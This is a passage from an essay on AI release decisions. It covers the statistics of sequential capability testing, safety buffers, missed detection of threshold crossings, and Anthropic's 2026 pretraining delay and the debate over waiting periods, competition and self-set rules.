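The FDA similarly wants companies to specify success criteria for each decision point in trials with interim decisions. The table shows how often models with different true success rates would pass each look without a success.

| True success rate | Limited access after 20 | General release after 51 |
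|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 36% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% |

A model exactly at the threshold is released with limited access more than a third of the time. In most of those cases, it succeeds at least once in the next 31 attempts, before general release. Releasing it with limited access is tolerable only if the developer can withdraw access and the vetted users are trustworthy.

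The design also sends 40% of models with a 1% success rate to the specialists. They might find that the model had seen the answer in advance, or that it had got past the hardest part of the task by a method that would work elsewhere. If they find no reason to discard the result, it stays in the count. Under the panel prior, a model with one success needs 54 attempts in total for limited access and 91 for general release. Allowing models to be cleared after one success raises the chance of a false clearance at the threshold from 7.3% to 9.8%.

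If the outsiders reject the panel's opinion, the looks come later.

| Prior | First look | Second look | General release if θ = 5% | General release if θ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, Beta(1,39) | 20 | 51 | 7.3% | 60% |
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 58 | 89 | 1.0% | 41% |
| Outside reviewer, Beta(2,18) | 74 | 111 | 0.3% | 33% |

Under the panel prior, a test that misses a fifth of dangerous models can't lower the probability that a model is dangerous below 3.0%, even if every attempt fails. More attempts therefore can't bring the probability under the 1% limit for general release, so the developer should start preparing a different test before the first one ends.

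### Testing one model after another

A clearance applies to only one model, and the next may already be in training. Because developers can't test constantly, they usually leave what Shah and colleagues call a safety buffer between an alert threshold, like Google DeepMind's, and the real threshold for dangerous capability. They express this buffer in months or in effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms.

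In the running example, suppose success rates double every four months, the developer tests every three months, and new safeguards take a month to prepare. The success rate could double between one test and the time safeguards prepared after the next test are ready, so the developer should show that θ is below 2.5% instead of 5%. With the panel prior and 95% confidence, that takes 80 straight failures instead of 20.

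Testing every seven months would leave time for the success rate to double twice, so the developer would have to show that θ is below 1.25%, which takes 200 failures. The two schedules require similar numbers of attempts per year, but the longer interval relies more on the forecast. If success rates double every two months instead, a model at the 2.5% limit reaches 10% before the safeguards are ready, while one at the 1.25% limit reaches 20%.

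Developers don't always explain how they choose safety buffers and test frequency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework a score of only 10% for test frequency because the framework mentioned a safety buffer without stating its size or what determined how often the tests ran.

#### How a crossing can go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests cover some levels of ability better than others. They place all dangers on a single scale, y, on which the newest AI model's true level is y_t. Tests for levels above y_t never detect anything, and a function r(y) gives the tests' sensitivity at each level up to and including y_t. The evaluator reports the highest level any test has detected, so the report can be too low but never too high.

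If the threshold is y* and the model has passed it, the chance of missing this is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. Just past the threshold, this total is close to zero, so the evaluator will almost certainly miss the crossing. The total grows as the model improves, because more tests fall within that range. If sensitivity is constant at 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing is 61% when the model is one unit past the threshold, 37% at two units and 8% at five.

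The illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published chances that evaluators still haven't noticed the crossing when models reach the top of the scale.

| | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good tests at every level | Below 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| The same drop, with the threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

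The last row shows the risk of setting a threshold where few good tests exist. Even when evaluators notice that danger has crossed the threshold, they notice late. If danger rises by one unit per time step and the tests are equally good at every level, the average delay is 0.5 steps with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with the less sensitive ones.

Bova and colleagues conclude that a limited budget should cover both tests near the current level of ability and harder ones. If evaluators concentrate on the current level, their estimates fall further behind over time. If they test only at the threshold, they can't see models approaching it. In the running example, the developer would need easier practice networks to measure the trend and harder ones to show how far past the threshold a model has gone. Results from the easier networks could also give the next expert panel a firmer basis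 for its prior.

Competition makes this harder. In one simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut spending as the rewards for moving quickly grow. The tests' estimates are accurate for a while but fall behind just after models cross the threshold. This timing is especially bad because the earlier accuracy gives people a reason to trust the tests.

The model is simple, and its figures are only illustrations. Real dangers don't lie on a single scale, and real tests can raise false alarms. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations from two organisations and couldn't work out the tests' sensitivity from them.

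### What a pause costs and buys

A pause is worthwhile if the developer uses the time to learn something or to reduce the harm. In the running example, after 20 failures and with L at 19 times c, release has an expected loss of 0.92c. If the developer used a pause to build safeguards that prevented three quarters of the harm, the expected loss would fall to 0.23c, so the pause would be worth up to 0.69c. With those safeguards, release would be the better choice at any probability below 17%. The panel's initial probability of 13.5% is already below that threshold, so the developer would choose release without running any tests. Overestimating the safeguards can therefore be as dangerous as starting with an overconfident prior.

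Anthropic provided a real case when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is the long first phase of training on large amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Alignment means how reliably the model acts as its developers intend.

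This differs from an if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as delaying development if a capability arrives before the safeguards for it are ready. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic could act only on what it expected of the model. In the running example's terms, it had a prior but no attempts. OpenAI's earlier pause, by contrast, followed an incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

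Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that in the group's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

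The two or three days measure how much later the danger arrives, but Anthropic's stated aim was to be better prepared for it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that include alignment. Over six weeks, 100 people would contribute 600 person-weeks of work. Whether this is worth the delay depends on what they achieve, which outsiders can't yet judge. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false public claim on this scale.

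Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Two estimates of the effects use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent.

| Waiting period | Lifland: delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*: delay to superintelligence |
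|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These estimates assume that a company applies the wait to every new model, rather than delaying one training run once. A waiting period also gives testers a fixed amount of time. Fourteen days is enough for most automated tests and perhaps some expert red-teaming, but participants in the laboratory trial needed eight weeks for their sessions alone. A 60-day wait could just fit such a trial if the organisers had everything ready.

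The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the commitment is far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the companies to a car driving through fog near a cliff, which needs to stop rather than slow down slightly. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. If a year or two of careful work would be enough, a modest slowdown might provide much of the time needed. Lifland expects it to take many years, in which case six weeks would make very little difference.

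### Objections to the calculation

#### Nobody knows the size of the loss

A developer can estimate the revenue it loses by withholding a model, but nobody can reliably estimate the monetary cost of a pandemic or of losing control of an AI system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent standards for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem. It also notes that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) become less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

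If the tests can reveal the capability, the exact size of L has a limited effect on how much testing is needed. Raising the ratio of L to c from 99 to 9,999 adds 90 attempts, which are easy to run if the task is automated. But if the test misses a fifth of dangerous models, the 3.0% floor means that no number of failed attempts can justify release once L is more than about 32 times c. A second, independent test raises that limit to about 160 times c. For a catastrophic loss, the developer may therefore gain more by estimating what its tests miss than by refining its estimate of L.

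A developer can also add a limit that no estimate of the benefits can override. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, the agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of serious harm is below a separate maximum. The equivalent for a release would be a fixed ceiling on p, perhaps 1%, that applies even when the estimated losses would permit 5%. This makes the theory less neat, but it prevents a developer from justifying a risky release by claiming enormous benefits.

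Lifland would rely less on such assessments. He would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research than block models that reach certain capability thresholds without better safeguards. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but a cap would also slow harmless research.

#### Rivals change the costs

A developer may believe that if it withholds a dangerous model, a rival will soon release a similar one. Suppose it puts the chance of this at 80% and thinks that losing customers to the rival would double the cost of withholding. Its own release would then add only a fifth of the original expected harm, and the ratio of L to c would fall from 19 to 1.9. The company would prefer release at any probability of danger below 34%, so the panel prior would be enough for it to release without any tests.

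The rival can make the same calculation. Both companies then release models they would have held back if each could have relied on the other to wait, which is why Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

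The calculation changes if restraint by one company influences the others. Amodei argues that it does because companies compete for staff, and when candidates choose an employer for its safety practices, they push its rivals to adopt the same practices. That would lower the 80%, but it is hard to know by how much. A binding rule for all the companies would address the problem more directly. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

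#### A developer can reopen its own rule

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds when designing a test, rather than debating them after the results come in. But a company can still change a rule it wrote itself. Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral commitment to pause and gave reasons that many people might accept.

Even a small change to the release rule during testing can undo much of a design's protection. Suppose the developer has promised to wait until p is below 1%, but the model succeeds once in the first 51 attempts. The developer then decides that it had exaggerated the potential harm and that 5% would be low enough. Under the new rule, a model with one success can go on general release after 54 attempts. If the developer always responds to a single success this way, the chance of releasing a model exactly at the threshold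 rises from 7.3% to 24%. Bova and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which people under a tight deadline dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

Fixing the rule in advance would help more if someone else had to approve any change. A company could also agree that changes apply only to later models, so it couldn't change the rule to let the model it was testing pass. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. After some earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of case-by-case decisions.

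Amodei now proposes that governments should be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this, although he expects the judgement calls to be disputed whoever makes them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with roughly the same access as employees. They could confirm that a developer had run every attempt it reported and left none out, but they couldn't make the developer follow its rule without the power to delay a release.
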